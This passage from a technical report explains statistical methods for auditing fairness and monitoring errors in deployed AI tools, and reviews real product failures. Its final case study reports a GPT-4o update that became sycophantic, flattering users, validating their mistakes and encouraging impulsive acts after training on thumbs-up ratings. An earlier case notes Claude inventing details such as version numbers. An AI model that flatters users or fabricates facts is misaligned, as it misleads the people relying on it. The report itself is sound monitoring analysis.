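| **Error rate** | 16% | 25% |
| **Sensitivity** | 60% | 86% |
| **Specificity** | 90% | 69% |
| **Share of flags that are right** | 60% | 60% |

In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025), Pfohl, Harris and colleagues conclude from cases like this that equal performance is an unreliable test of fairness. They suggest also comparing groups after weighting them to have a similar mix of people. If group B had group A's mix of risks, its error rate would also be 16%. That would show that the model treats people at the same risk alike. The comparison wouldn't help the 200 people in group B who receive false alarms, so a hospital might still want better tests for them.

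The weighted comparison also assumes that the recorded outcome is the right one. Roy and colleagues cite Obermeyer and colleagues' study of a widely used health score that rated Black patients as lower risk than equally ill white patients. The score used the cost of care as a stand-in for need, and the health system had spent less on Black patients. An audit that used cost as the correct answer would have missed this gap.

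When an illness becomes more common in one group, the share of that group that a model flags changes, as the reliability of alarms did in the earlier hospital example. If a model keeps flagging 80% of ill people and 10% of healthy people in both groups while the illness becomes twice as common in group B, it will flag a larger share of group B than before.

| | Both groups before, and group A after | Group B after |
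|---|---|---|
| Ill | 10% | 20% |
| Ill people flagged | 80% | 80% |
| Healthy people flagged | 10% | 10% |
| Everyone flagged | 17% | 24% |

The flag rate is 0.8 × 10% + 0.1 × 90% = 17% before the change and 0.8 × 20% + 0.1 × 80% = 24% after it. A team that required equal flag rates would find a new 7-point gap, but a team that required equal sensitivity would find none. Asiaee and Aryan prove that a useful model with fixed thresholds can't keep flag rates equal through such a change unless the shifts in the two groups happen to offset each other. Two measures can also move in opposite directions, as they did in the surgical models described earlier. A team should therefore choose its measure before it sees the results.

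### When nobody recorded the group

Many companies don't know their users' race, first language or education. Asking is the most direct solution, but few people answer. About 6% of LinkedIn's US members have reported their race or ethnicity in its voluntary survey, and they may differ from the rest.

The usual alternative in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates a person's race from their surname and address. It multiplies the share of people with that surname who belong to each race by the share of each race's population who live in that area, then scales the results so they add up to 100%. Suppose 70% of people with a certain surname are white and 30% are Black, and an area is home to 1 in 100,000 white Americans and 10 in 100,000 Black Americans. The products are in the ratio 0.7 to 3, so a person with that surname in that area has an 81% chance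 of being Black.

The method needs census tables of names, which few other countries have. *ℓBISG* (Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) replaces the tables with lists of typical names, which a language model can write. The paper's list included Lee as an Asian surname, but most Florida voters called Lee are white or Black, so *ℓBISG* also uses information about where each group lives.

Errors in these labels usually make a gap look smaller. Chasalow and colleagues show that, within one area, assigning everyone to their most likely group gives:

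estimated gap = true gap × (1 − *a* − *b*)

Here *a* and *b* are the shares of people in each labelled group who actually belong to the other group. Suppose names sort users into two equally large pools, the first 80% group B and the second 10% group B. If *e* is 15% for group B and 5% for group A, the pools' error rates are 13% and 6%. If the first pool is labelled "B" and the second "A", then *a* is 20%, *b* is 10%, and the measured gap is 7 points instead of the true 10.

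Counting people fractionally, so that someone in the first pool counts as 0.8 of a group B user, gives better estimates of each group's size. In Florida, it cut the error in the estimated white share of voters from 5.8 percentage points to 1.4. But it still understates the gap between the groups' error rates. In the example, it gives rates of 12.2% and 7.3%, a gap of only 4.9 points. LinkedIn's system weights people this way, so its findings of no significant disparity could partly reflect understated gaps.

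The team can recover the true gap by comparing the pools. Group B's share is 70 points higher in the first pool and the error rate is 7 points higher, so the error rate would rise by 10 points between a pool with no group B users and one with only group B users. This works only if a person's name has no connection with the errors they receive other than through their group. BIRDiE, the method that Chasalow and colleagues use to estimate disparities, relies on a similar assumption.

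Across different areas, the distortion can go in the opposite direction. In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) took 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had stated their race and matched them to average car insurance premiums for their postcode, age and sex. Inferring race from names and addresses labelled about a third of the Black voters as white.

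| How the researchers measured the gap | Black voters' extra premium, per month |
|---|---|
| Stated race | $2.66 |
| Inferred race, counting only the mixing of groups | $1.71 |
| Inferred race, full estimate | $3.42 |

Mixing the groups shrank the gap, as the formula predicts. But the full estimate overstated the gap because the mistakes in inferring race followed a pattern. Both the premium and the inferred race depend on where someone lives, so the people labelled Black tended to live where premiums were high. An audit of a house valuation model could make the same error. More accurate labels may not help much, since *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) cites evidence that the accuracy of inferred race is only weakly related to the accuracy of the estimated gap.

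For a chatbot or dictation tool, the team can observe a user's language or dialect directly. This is ideal if the team wants to know whether the tool serves speakers of that dialect worse. Using dialect as a stand-in for ethnicity, however, can exaggerate the gap between ethnic groups. Suppose 40% of an ethnic group write in a dialect for which the error rate *e* is 15%, and *e* is 5% for everyone else. The gap between dialects is 10 points, but the ethnic group's average error rate is 9%, so the gap between ethnic groups is only 4 points.

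### The privacy objection

Estimating people's race creates sensitive data about them, often without their agreement. Osoba and colleagues warn that someone could identify individuals from the results, that the company could later use the data to discriminate, and that users could lose trust in the company. These harms would most hurt the people the measurement is meant to protect.

Their main reply is that a company can't find or fix such gaps without measuring them. They also designed LinkedIn's system to hold as little data as possible. One team has the race probabilities and another has the product's results. The teams combine the two sets of data in encrypted form, so neither team sees both for any member. The system randomly changes about 5% of the survey answers, never assigns anyone a single race and deletes individual records afterwards. Testing it cost at least ten times as much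 as testing a comparable system run by one team.

These measures limit leaks and misuse, but they don't address objections to the estimate itself, including from a member who saw the survey and chose not to respond. A company could let people who object opt out, but this would make the sample less representative.

### Many groups at once

A team that tests 20 groups at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent and none of the gaps is real. Reporting the gap between the best- and worst-served groups instead is no safer. If six groups all have a true error rate of 10% and the team labels 100 outputs from each, that gap will average about 7.6 percentage points by chance.

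Small groups can therefore reverse a conclusion. Narla tested a method for reducing gaps in 14 cases where the gaps started out large, and it seemed to fail in five. The method succeeded in all five when Narla either set a minimum group size or chose the model's thresholds on separate data.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% level by the number of tests, so each of 20 groups must pass at 0.25%. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, but it raises the sample needed to tell 5% from 7% from 2,200 outputs per group to about 4,200. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of flagged groups that are false alarms, and works in three steps:

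1. Sort the *p*-values, which measure how surprising each gap would be if there were no real difference, from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the first with 0.05 × 1/20, the second with 0.05 × 2/20, and so on.
3. Find the last one that is no larger than its limit, and flag that group and all those before it.

If the four smallest *p*-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.007 and 0.02 and the rest are above 0.05, this procedure flags three groups and Bonferroni flags one. This procedure suits a screening check that someone will follow up, while Bonferroni suits a public accusation.

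Gaps are harder to interpret when groups overlap. Suppose half of users are women, a fifth are Black and a tenth are Black women. If the error rate is 15% for Black women and 5% for everyone else, it is 7% for women overall and 10% for Black users overall. A team could find both gaps and miss that they come from the same people. Tang and colleagues prove their guarantee for the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure only when groups don't overlap, and *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) also sets overlapping groups aside as needing more care.

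Testing every combination of traits quickly increases the number of labels needed. Six racial categories, two sexes and four age bands make 48 groups, which would need over 100,000 labels at 2,200 per group. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025), which measured false positives on comments that mention one or more religions, reduced the noise by giving rare combinations less weight. Ferrara and colleagues warn that weighting by size can hide serious unfairness to small groups. For example, a 10-point gap in a group with 5% of users would count as only half a point, the same as its effect on the overall average.

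### Outcomes that nobody sees

Reviewers can usually check a chatbot's rejected answers as well as its accepted ones. A lender can't check whether its refusals were right, because refused applicants never get the chance to repay. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. The invented example below assumes that a lender always follows its model's advice.

| Per 1,000 applicants | Group A | Group B |
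|---|---|---|
| Approved | 800 | 500 |
| Approved, then defaulted | 40 | 25 |
| Refused, but would have repaid (unseen) | 80 | 300 |
| Error rate among approved applicants | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| **Error rate among all applicants** | 12.0% | 32.5% |

The lender's records show no gap. Without the unseen row, the lender knows only that *e* lies between 4% and 24% for group A and between 2.5% and 52.5% for group B, so it can't tell which group the model serves worse.

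The lender can predict the missing outcomes with another model, an approach that *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) examines. That model learns only from approved applicants, so its predictions will be misleading if refused applicants with similar records would have behaved differently. The lender can get more reliable evidence by approving a small random sample of the applicants its lending model would refuse. With 200 such loans in group B, it could estimate that group's error rate to within about 3.4 percentage points, but it would have to absorb about 80 defaults.

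Courts have less freedom to experiment. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes how detaining a defendant before trial prevents anyone from observing whether that person would have returned to court or committed another crime if released.

In medicine, unequal testing can create a false gap by making a model look better at detecting illness in the group that doctors test less. Suppose a model flags 80 of 100 ill patients in each of two groups, and doctors later test half of the unflagged patients in group A but only a tenth of those in group B. They will find about 10 missed cases in group A and 2 in group B. The model's sensitivity will appear to be 89% in group A and 98% in group B, although it is 80% in both.

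Some people never enter the records. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) gives the example of a firm where women know not to apply. Its hires could look fair when compared with its applicants. Similarly, the next audit of a chatbot's outputs will miss people who stopped using it because it made too many mistakes.

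## Which statistical monitors detect a rise, and how soon?

Only a monitor that counts adjudicated errors can show directly that a tool's error rate has risen. With 200 audited outputs a week, a standard control chart detects a rise from 5% to 8% in about a month. If the rise affects only a group that supplies 5% of the traffic, gathering the same evidence takes about a year and a half. Monitors that track inputs or outputs can detect a change sooner because they need no labels, but they often raise alarms about harmless changes and miss some harmful ones.

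### Inputs, outputs and errors

*Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) separates monitoring that needs the correct answers, or labels, from monitoring that doesn't. An input monitor compares a tool's current inputs, such as patients' ages or the language of users' questions, with its inputs at release. An output monitor does the same for outputs, such as the share of patients flagged. An error monitor needs labels, which come from audits like those described earlier or from later outcomes. The last row of the table adds a fourth kind of monitor, for over-reliance.

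| Monitor | Can see | Can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | New kinds of user or case, faulty data feeds | Whether errors have risen |
| Outputs | More or fewer flags, changes in stated confidence | Whether the outputs are right |
| Adjudicated errors | A rise in *e*, whatever the cause | The cause, or whether users caught the errors |
| Accepted errors | A rise in *r*, including one caused by less checking | Whether the tool or its users changed, unless the team also tracks *e* |

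A shift in inputs does not always mean more errors. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) trained a model to read clean handwritten digits and then tested it on distorted ones. An input monitor could have flagged every distortion, but only one consistently raised the error rate by more than the paper's 10-point tolerance. That distortion moved the digit within the image, and to a human reader it looked like the mildest.

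Errors can also rise while inputs stay the same. Slower price growth in Cook County's cheaper southern suburbs left new valuations too high. The houses still had the same rooms and addresses, so a monitor of their recorded features would have missed the slowdown.

Output monitors can catch some faults quickly. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026), a review from a working group hosted by the UK medicines regulator, describes a software update to mammography equipment that tripled the share of women an AI system recalled for further tests, though nobody had changed the AI. A chart of the weekly recall rate would have shown the jump before anyone knew which recalls were wrong. But the recall rate can also rise because more women have cancer, and then the extra recalls may be right.

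Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, propose testing for a shift in the data first, and for a loss of performance only if the first test finds a shift. This saves labels only if the first test doesn't need them, but testing for a change in the relationship between inputs and outcomes does require labels. In Cook County, a team that used only an input monitor as the first stage would never have gone on to test performance.

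An error monitor can detect a rise only after the true outcomes, or labels, are known. If a model predicts death within 30 days, the labels arrive a month after the predictions. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, suggest also tracking how well such a model predicts survival to five days, as an early warning. A false alarm from this substitute does little harm if the team checks it against the 30-day outcomes before changing anything.

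### The cumulative-sum chart

A small, lasting rise in errors is hard to see in any one batch of audited outputs. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence from successive batches. Suppose a team audits 200 outputs a week and expects 10 errors, a rate of 5%. It wants to detect a rise to 8%, or 16 errors. It sets a reference value halfway between the two, at 13, and then does the following for each batch:

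1. Count the errors and subtract 13.
2. Add the result to the running total.
3. If the total is below zero, set it to zero.
4. Raise an alarm if the total has reached 12.

If *x*<sub>t</sub> is the number of errors in batch *t* and *S*<sub>t</sub> is the running total, then:

*S*<sub>t</sub> = max(0, *S*<sub>t−1</sub> + *x*<sub>t</sub> − 13)

In this invented run, the error rate rises just before batch 4.

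| Batch | Errors | Errors minus 13 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | −4 | 0 |
| 2 | 14 | +1 | 1 |
| 3 | 10 | −3 | 0 |
| 4 | 17 | +4 | 4 |
| 5 | 15 | +2 | 6 |
| 6 | 18 | +5 | 11 |
| 7 | 14 | +1 | 12 (alarm) |

Before the rise, the average batch has three errors fewer than the reference value, so the total keeps returning to zero. After the rise, the average batch has three errors more than the reference value, so the total takes about 12/3 = 4 batches to reach the alarm line. The true average is closer to 4.5 batches, because the total moves in jumps and usually overshoots the line. If the error rate never rises, false alarms are more than 2,000 batches apart on average.

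A simpler rule checks each batch on its own and raises an alarm if the count is more than three standard deviations above normal, which here means 20 errors or more. It would have missed all four bad batches in the table. On average it takes between five and six batches to detect the same rise, and it gives a false alarm about once in 375 batches. It is still useful for sudden failures, since a batch with 30 errors would set off either alarm at once.

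The chart works best for the size of rise that the team designed it to detect. If errors rise only to 6%, the average batch has 12, which is below the reference value, so the total tends to fall back to zero. The team could lower the reference value to 11, but the total would gain only one error per batch and take at least 12 batches to reach the same line. Chance variation would also push the total higher, so the team would have to raise the line to avoid false alarms, which would add more delay.

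An error chart also can't show that users have started to check less. If *w*, the share of errors that users accept, doubles from 40% to 80%, the number of accepted errors in each batch rises from about four to eight, but the error chart still shows 10. A second chart that counts only accepted errors would detect the change using the same audited outputs.

A rise takes much longer to detect in a small group. A group with 5% of the traffic supplies about 10 of the 200 outputs in each batch, so it takes 20 batches to collect 200 outputs from that group. The four-batch delay becomes 80 batches, which is about 18 months at one batch a week.

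The overall chart doesn't solve this problem, because even if the group's error rate triples, as in the earlier chatbot example, the average batch has only 11 errors, still below the reference value of 13. Auditing a separate 200 outputs from the group each week would bring the delay back to about four weeks, but it would double the team's labelling work.

### The cost of looking every week

Many teams would instead run an ordinary significance test each week and act when it is significant at the 5% level. False alarms then accumulate over time, as they do when a team tests many groups at once. If the error rate never changes and the team tests fresh data every week, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95<sup>52</sup>, or 93%. Testing all the data so far each week lowers this chance because successive results resemble each other, but it is still about a third after a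 year and keeps growing.

Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated data whose true average never changed and tested it using an ordinary method with a 10% false-alarm limit. The false-alarm rate stayed within the limit when they checked each sequence once, at a size fixed in advance, but quickly exceeded it when they checked after every new observation.

One fix is to divide the permitted false-alarm rate among the checks, as the Bonferroni correction does among groups. If the first check gets half of the 5%, the second a quarter and so on, the total stays within 5%. But the tenth check then gets only about 0.005%, so it would detect only a very large rise. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that with this division, the margin of error didn't shrink as data accumulated. Letting the shares shrink more slowly works better, but the checks still need more evidence than necessary because this method ignores how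 much successive tests have in common.

A sequential test avoids the problem because it stays valid however often the team checks it. One type works like a bet against the claim that the error rate is still 5% or lower. The team starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and multiplies it by 0.08/0.05 = 1.6 each time an audited output is wrong, and by 0.92/0.95 = 0.968 each time one is right. If the error rate is 5%, the bet is fair, since 0.05 × 1.6 + 0.95 × 0.968 = 1, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The team can therefore check after every audited output and raise an alarm at 20, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the tool's life.

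If the error rate is 8% from the start, the stake reaches 20 after about 370 outputs, or roughly two batches. A late rise takes longer to detect. After ten good batches, the stake has typically shrunk to less than a millionth, and recovering from that takes about ten more batches at 8%. The cumulative-sum chart avoids this delay by never letting its total fall below zero. But it lacks the lifetime guarantee, and will eventually give a false alarm if it runs long enough.

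Podkopaev and Ramdas's test raises an alarm when the lowest plausible error rate since release exceeds the highest plausible error rate at release plus a tolerance for rises too small to matter. The team recalculates the lowest plausible rate as labels arrive. If the error rate may drift, that figure applies to the average over the whole period since release, which rises slowly when a long period with few errors came first. Suppose a tool has a 5% error rate for 50 weeks, then 8%, and the tolerance is one percentage point. The average doesn't pass 6% until 25 weeks after the rise, so the test can't reliably detect the rise before then.

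One remedy is to start a new test at every check and act on the first alarm from any of them. With a 5% false-alarm limit for each test, this guarantees only that false alarms are at least 20 checks apart on average.

AI graders can shorten the delay somewhat. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) combined a few true labels with many made by a model, and used the true labels to correct the bias in the model's labels, much as Kim's method does for a single audit. In one test they monitored a small language model answering exam-style questions, with one true label and 15 unlabelled answers at each step. They gave it harder questions from step 200 onwards.

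| | Step |
|---|---|
| Harder questions begin | 200 |
| Average error rate since the start passes the limit | 280 |
| Alarm, true labels and model-made labels | about 500 |
| Alarm, true labels only | about 530 |

The extra labels saved about 30 steps out of 250. Better graders saved more, and with GPT-4.1 the alarm came at about step 450. In a similar test on images, a method that used no true labels gave no alarm during the experiment. Zhang and colleagues generally allowed a generous 25% chance of a false alarm. A stricter limit would have lengthened all these delays.

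### Windows that adjust to the data

Counting errors can miss a loss of calibration in models that predict risks. Guan and colleagues describe a study of seven models of acute kidney injury over nine years. The models kept ranking patients about as well as before, but their predicted risks drifted away from the actual rates. A simple way to track this drift is to subtract the average predicted risk from the share of patients who had the outcome. If the average predicted risk is 10% but 14% of patients fall ill, the calibration error is 4 percentage points.

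The team then has to decide how many recent patients to include. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, a study of hospital patients with COVID-19, used a window of 2,000 patients that moved forward 500 at a time, and updated the models when miscalibration in the window passed a threshold. If a 4-point error appeared suddenly, the next window would include only 500 affected patients and show an error of about 1 point. The full 4 points would take four moves to appear. A window of 500 would show them after one move, but its 95% margin of error would be about 2.6 points, compared with 1.3 for the window of 2,000.

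Adaptive windowing uses a window of recent data that grows while calibration is stable. After each new patient or batch, the software tries every way of dividing the window into an older and a newer part and compares their average calibration errors. If the two parts differ by more than would be expected by chance, it raises an alarm and discards the older part. The threshold must account for the sizes of the parts and the number of divisions tried.

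After an alarm, the window holds mostly data from after the change, which the team can use to recalibrate the model. After a long stable period, the window is large, so the method can compare new patients with a precise baseline. However, the threshold is strict, so the method may take a long time to detect small or gradual changes.

The average can also hide errors in opposite directions. If a model predicts risks 4 points too high for half of patients and 4 points too low for the rest, the average error is zero. Using a separate window for each group would reveal these errors, but detection would again take longest for small groups. According to Davis and colleagues, current practice is to maintain one model for the whole patient population.

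### When a warning prevents the outcome

A useful medical tool can look as if it is failing because staff act on its warnings. Suppose a model flags 100 patients as likely to develop dangerously low blood pressure, and 60 of them would do so without treatment. Staff treat the flagged patients and prevent 40 of the 60 cases. The records then show 100 warnings and 20 cases, so the share of warnings that look right falls from 60% to 20%. Feng, Phillips and colleagues point out that the more effective the tool is, the faster its performance will seem to decline. A model retrained on these records would rate such patients as fairly low-risk.

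The cleanest solution is to hide the model's predictions for a random sample of patients and track their outcomes. This gives an unbiased estimate of the model's accuracy, but it may deny some patients a warning that would have helped them, so a hospital may not consider it ethical.

*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) proposes monitoring only the patients who received standard care alone, since the algorithm's warning didn't change their outcomes. Most of these patients have low predicted risk, so the algorithm's overall error rate among them can change just because staff start to treat more people. The procedure therefore checks whether patients with a given predicted risk still fall ill as often as before.

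The monitor first estimates how predicted risk relates to actual outcomes, using data from a period when the team assumes the model is sound. For each later untreated patient, it measures how far the outcome departs from the one expected under that relationship. It adds up these departures from every possible starting date and keeps the largest total, because nobody knows when a decline might have begun. To set the alarm threshold, it repeatedly simulates the same patients' outcomes as if nothing had changed and finds how large the total would get by chance.

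The method is valid under either of two conditions. The first is that the choice of whom to treat is unrelated to who would have fallen ill without treatment, among patients with the same predicted risk and, if the team adjusts for them, the same other recorded characteristics. Under the second, staff can use information that isn't in the records, as long as the resulting bias stays constant over time. The second condition would fail if, for instance, doctors began to distrust the model and relied more on their own judgement. In a simulation where such a change coincided with a decline in the model, the chance of detecting the decline fell by 30%.

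They also simulated three levels of trust. In the first, treatment did not depend on the model's prediction. In the second, staff treated patients at a rate equal to their predicted risk. In the third, called over-trust, staff treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and almost nobody below it.

When the model deteriorated mainly for high-risk patients, the monitor's alarm came substantially later if staff trusted the model more. Suppose 100 high-risk patients arrive each month. If staff treat half of them, the 50 untreated patients can reveal the problem, but if staff treat 98, only two can, and gathering the same evidence takes 25 times as long. When the model deteriorated equally for low-risk patients, trust made little difference, because those patients stayed untreated and in the data. So if staff over-rely on a model's high-risk warnings, they accept more false warnings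 and also lose the evidence that would show the warnings were false.

Retraining also delayed alarms. After a large simulated change, the median alarm came 80 observations later for a model that the researchers kept retraining than for one they left unchanged. After a small change, the retrained model set off an alarm less than half the time, often because retraining had already corrected it.

The procedure has had one test on real records, from 2,434 surgical patients in San Francisco and a model that predicted nausea and vomiting after surgery. Monitoring started in December 2019. The chart began to climb in May 2020, and the alarm came about half a year later. The hospital's use of anti-nausea drugs and its mix of patients had both changed during the pandemic, so a real decline in the model's performance is plausible, but the records can't show which change caused it. The test was retrospective,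 and the researchers had set the chance of a false alarm at 20%.

### How many medical tools have a plan?

Few medical AI tools seem to have a public monitoring plan of any kind. Dolin and colleagues report that only 9% of those registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) include a plan for surveillance after release. That figure comes from a review of public summaries for 692 devices authorised up to 2023, of which 62 described a prospective study for this purpose. Such a study is narrower than a surveillance plan, and a company may monitor its product without saying so in the summary. The 9% therefore measures what companies disclosed, and the share of tools actually monitored could be higher.

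The figure is also getting old. According to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, the FDA had authorised 1,357 such devices by 5 December 2025, nearly twice as many as the review covered. There seems to be no newer count of surveillance plans. The closest is in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025), which reports that 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%) had a predetermined change control plan. Such a plan specifies in advance how a company may update its model and how it will test the updates. It doesn't commit the company to looking for a rise in errors, so 16.7% isn't evidence that the 9% has improved.

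Reports of harm are a poor substitute for planned monitoring. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined the FDA's database of adverse events for AI devices authorised from 2010 to 2023 and found that much of the information was missing and the rest was often inaccurate or vague.

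## What have checks on real products caught and missed?

In four product failures between 2020 and 2026, people usually noticed the fault before automated checks did. Faulty versions of Claude and ChatGPT passed their companies' tests, and nurses' complaints led a hospital to switch off a sepsis alarm. These cases can't show how often checks fail, because the public seldom hears about faults that companies catch before release or that nobody notices.

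### Misrouted requests to Claude

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. One was a routing error that, from 5 August, sent some short requests to servers Anthropic was preparing for very long inputs. At first it affected 0.8% of requests to the Claude Sonnet 4 model. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers sent many more requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

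About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. Some had many more because the routing was "sticky", meaning that once the wrong server had answered a request, it usually answered the follow-up messages too. Suppose 1,000 users send 100 requests each, and 0.8% of them, or 800 requests, go to the wrong servers. If those 800 were scattered at random, they would affect about 550 users, mostly once or twice each. If they came in runs of 20 from the same user, they would affect at most 40 users, each at least 20 times.

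In its first weeks, the fault would hardly have changed the overall error rate. Suppose misrouting raised a request's chance of error from 5% to 15%. With 0.8% of traffic affected, the overall rate would rise from 5% to 5.08%, and a team would need about 1.2 million labelled outputs from before the change and as many from after it to detect the rise reliably. With 16% affected, the overall rate would be 6.6%, and about 3,300 outputs from each period would be enough. Comparing error rates on the two kinds of server would take only about 140 outputs from each, but someone would have to think of sorting the outputs by server type.

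Updates on 25 and 26 August introduced the other two faults. One put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers and obvious syntax errors into code. The other sometimes excluded the most likely option when Claude was picking the next word or word fragment.

Anthropic normally checks updates with benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), safety tests, performance measurements, spot checks by engineers and trial releases to small groups. These checks missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported. The word-selection fault was especially hard to reproduce because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

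Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish these reports from the usual variation in feedback and didn't start investigating until late in the month. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff didn't immediately connect them with that day's traffic change. On 2 September, the company withdrew the update that corrupted text. On 4 September, it began releasing a fix for the routing error, 30 days after the error began. It reversed the word-selection change for one model the same day and for another on 12 September, after further user reports.

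Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests and plans to run them continuously on its live systems. Such tests would need to be large or frequent to catch a fault like this one early. If a fault affects 0.8% of requests, there is a 45% chance that none of 100 independent test requests will be affected.

### Three changes to Claude Code

In spring 2026, users complained for weeks that Claude Code had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the decline to three changes.

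| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | 34 |
| Earlier reasoning repeatedly deleted in resumed sessions | 26 March | 10 April | 15 |
| New instruction to keep replies short | 16 April | 20 April | 4 |

The effort setting and the deletion fault affected the models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and the new instruction also affected Opus 4.7. Developers who connected their own software directly to Anthropic's models saw no change. Because each fault reached different users at different times, the complaints looked inconsistent. Anthropic began to investigate in early March, but at first its staff did not reproduce the problems, either by using the product themselves or by running evaluations.

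Anthropic deliberately lowered the reasoning effort after its tests showed slightly worse results but much shorter waits on most tasks. It judged the trade worthwhile, but users disagreed. The tests had caught the loss of quality in this case, and Anthropic misjudged how much it mattered.

The deletion fault was an ordinary programming error. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to clear Claude's old reasoning once. Instead, it cleared the reasoning on every later turn, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. The error got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and daily use by staff. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce inside the company, and finding the cause took more than a week. Anthropic later ran its own AI review tool on the faulty code.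 Opus 4.7 found the error when it could see all the relevant code, while Opus 4.6 missed it.

Claude Code's instruction to keep replies short had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic found the fault only after complaints about Claude Code prompted an investigation, in which it removed lines from the product's instructions to measure the effect of each and used a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop, and the company withdrew the instruction immediately.

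Estimates of the damage vary widely. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, reports that the security firm TrustedSec measured a 47% fall in the quality of Claude's code, based on defects, security problems and completed tasks. This isn't comparable with Anthropic's 3%, which covers one of the three changes on one evaluation. Nolan also cites tests by Veracode, another security firm, in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of tasks, compared with 51% for Opus 4.1 and 50% for Sonnet 4.5. Those figures are nearly equal and compare different models, so they are weak evidence of a decline over one month.

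TrustedSec's chief executive, Dave Kennedy, warned that novice developers wouldn't catch the flaws. If he is right, the complaints came mostly from people who rejected bad output, and Anthropic heard least about the errors users accepted. A user quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* found the same problem in automated work, where lapses stay "silent until 3 tasks downstream".

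Anthropic published its full explanation on 23 April, 50 days after the first change. According to Nolan, Anthropic's earlier statements had implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. The company rejects the charge that it wasn't open about the problems.

### A user's audit of her own logs

On 2 April, Stella Laurenzo, a Claude Code user, posted her own analysis of 6,852 sessions containing 234,760 tool calls, which are actions such as opening a file or running a command. According to *Has Your AI Model Gotten Stupider?*, one of her main results was that Claude read code about 6.6 times for every edit before February and only about twice afterwards. She also reported that its reasoning had become much shorter.

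Boris Cherny, who works on Claude Code, replied on the discussion site Hacker News. The table combines his reply with Anthropic's later explanation.

| Laurenzo's finding | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|
| Reasoning about 67% shorter by late February | Partly accepted: Cherny named two changes that would have affected it |
| Reasoning missing from the logs | Disputed as evidence: a display change had hidden the reasoning without shortening it |
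| Far fewer reads before each edit | Neither confirmed nor disputed |

The two changes Cherny named were the lower default effort and "adaptive thinking", which lets the model decide how long to reason. The lower default took effect in early March, so it can't explain a fall that had already happened by late February. Adaptive thinking became the default on 9 February, which fits the timing better, but it isn't among the three causes in Anthropic's explanation.

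Some further evidence suggests that adaptive thinking contributed. In another reply, Cherny described five transcripts from a user who had selected high effort. Claude had invented details, such as a software version number, in turns where it did no reasoning. Cherny suspected that adaptive thinking had allotted too little reasoning to those turns, and Anthropic was still investigating.

The fall in reads per edit is Laurenzo's strongest result because hidden reasoning can't have caused it. But it measures how Claude worked, not how often it was wrong, and because the logs come from one user, a change in her tasks could also have caused it. The logs were still a useful monitor because they recorded a change in behaviour without relying on anyone's impression of quality.

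### An update that users liked

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes in detail the checks made before the release.

OpenAI had tested the update on prepared sets of questions (offline evaluations), and most results looked good. It had also run A/B tests, which give some users the new version and others the old one, and those who tried the new version seemed to like it. Safety tests focused on other dangers. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly identified sycophancy, and the release process had no specific test for it. OpenAI trusted the favourable results over the testers' doubts and later said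 this was "the wrong call".

Part of the cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

User ratings can't reveal errors that users like. In an invented example, 100 people each ask about a false belief they hold. They give a thumbs-up to 50% of answers that correct them and 90% of answers that agree with them.

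| Per 100 mistaken users | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Model corrects the mistake | 80 | 30 |
| Model agrees with the mistake | 20 | 70 |
| Thumbs-up | 58 | 78 |

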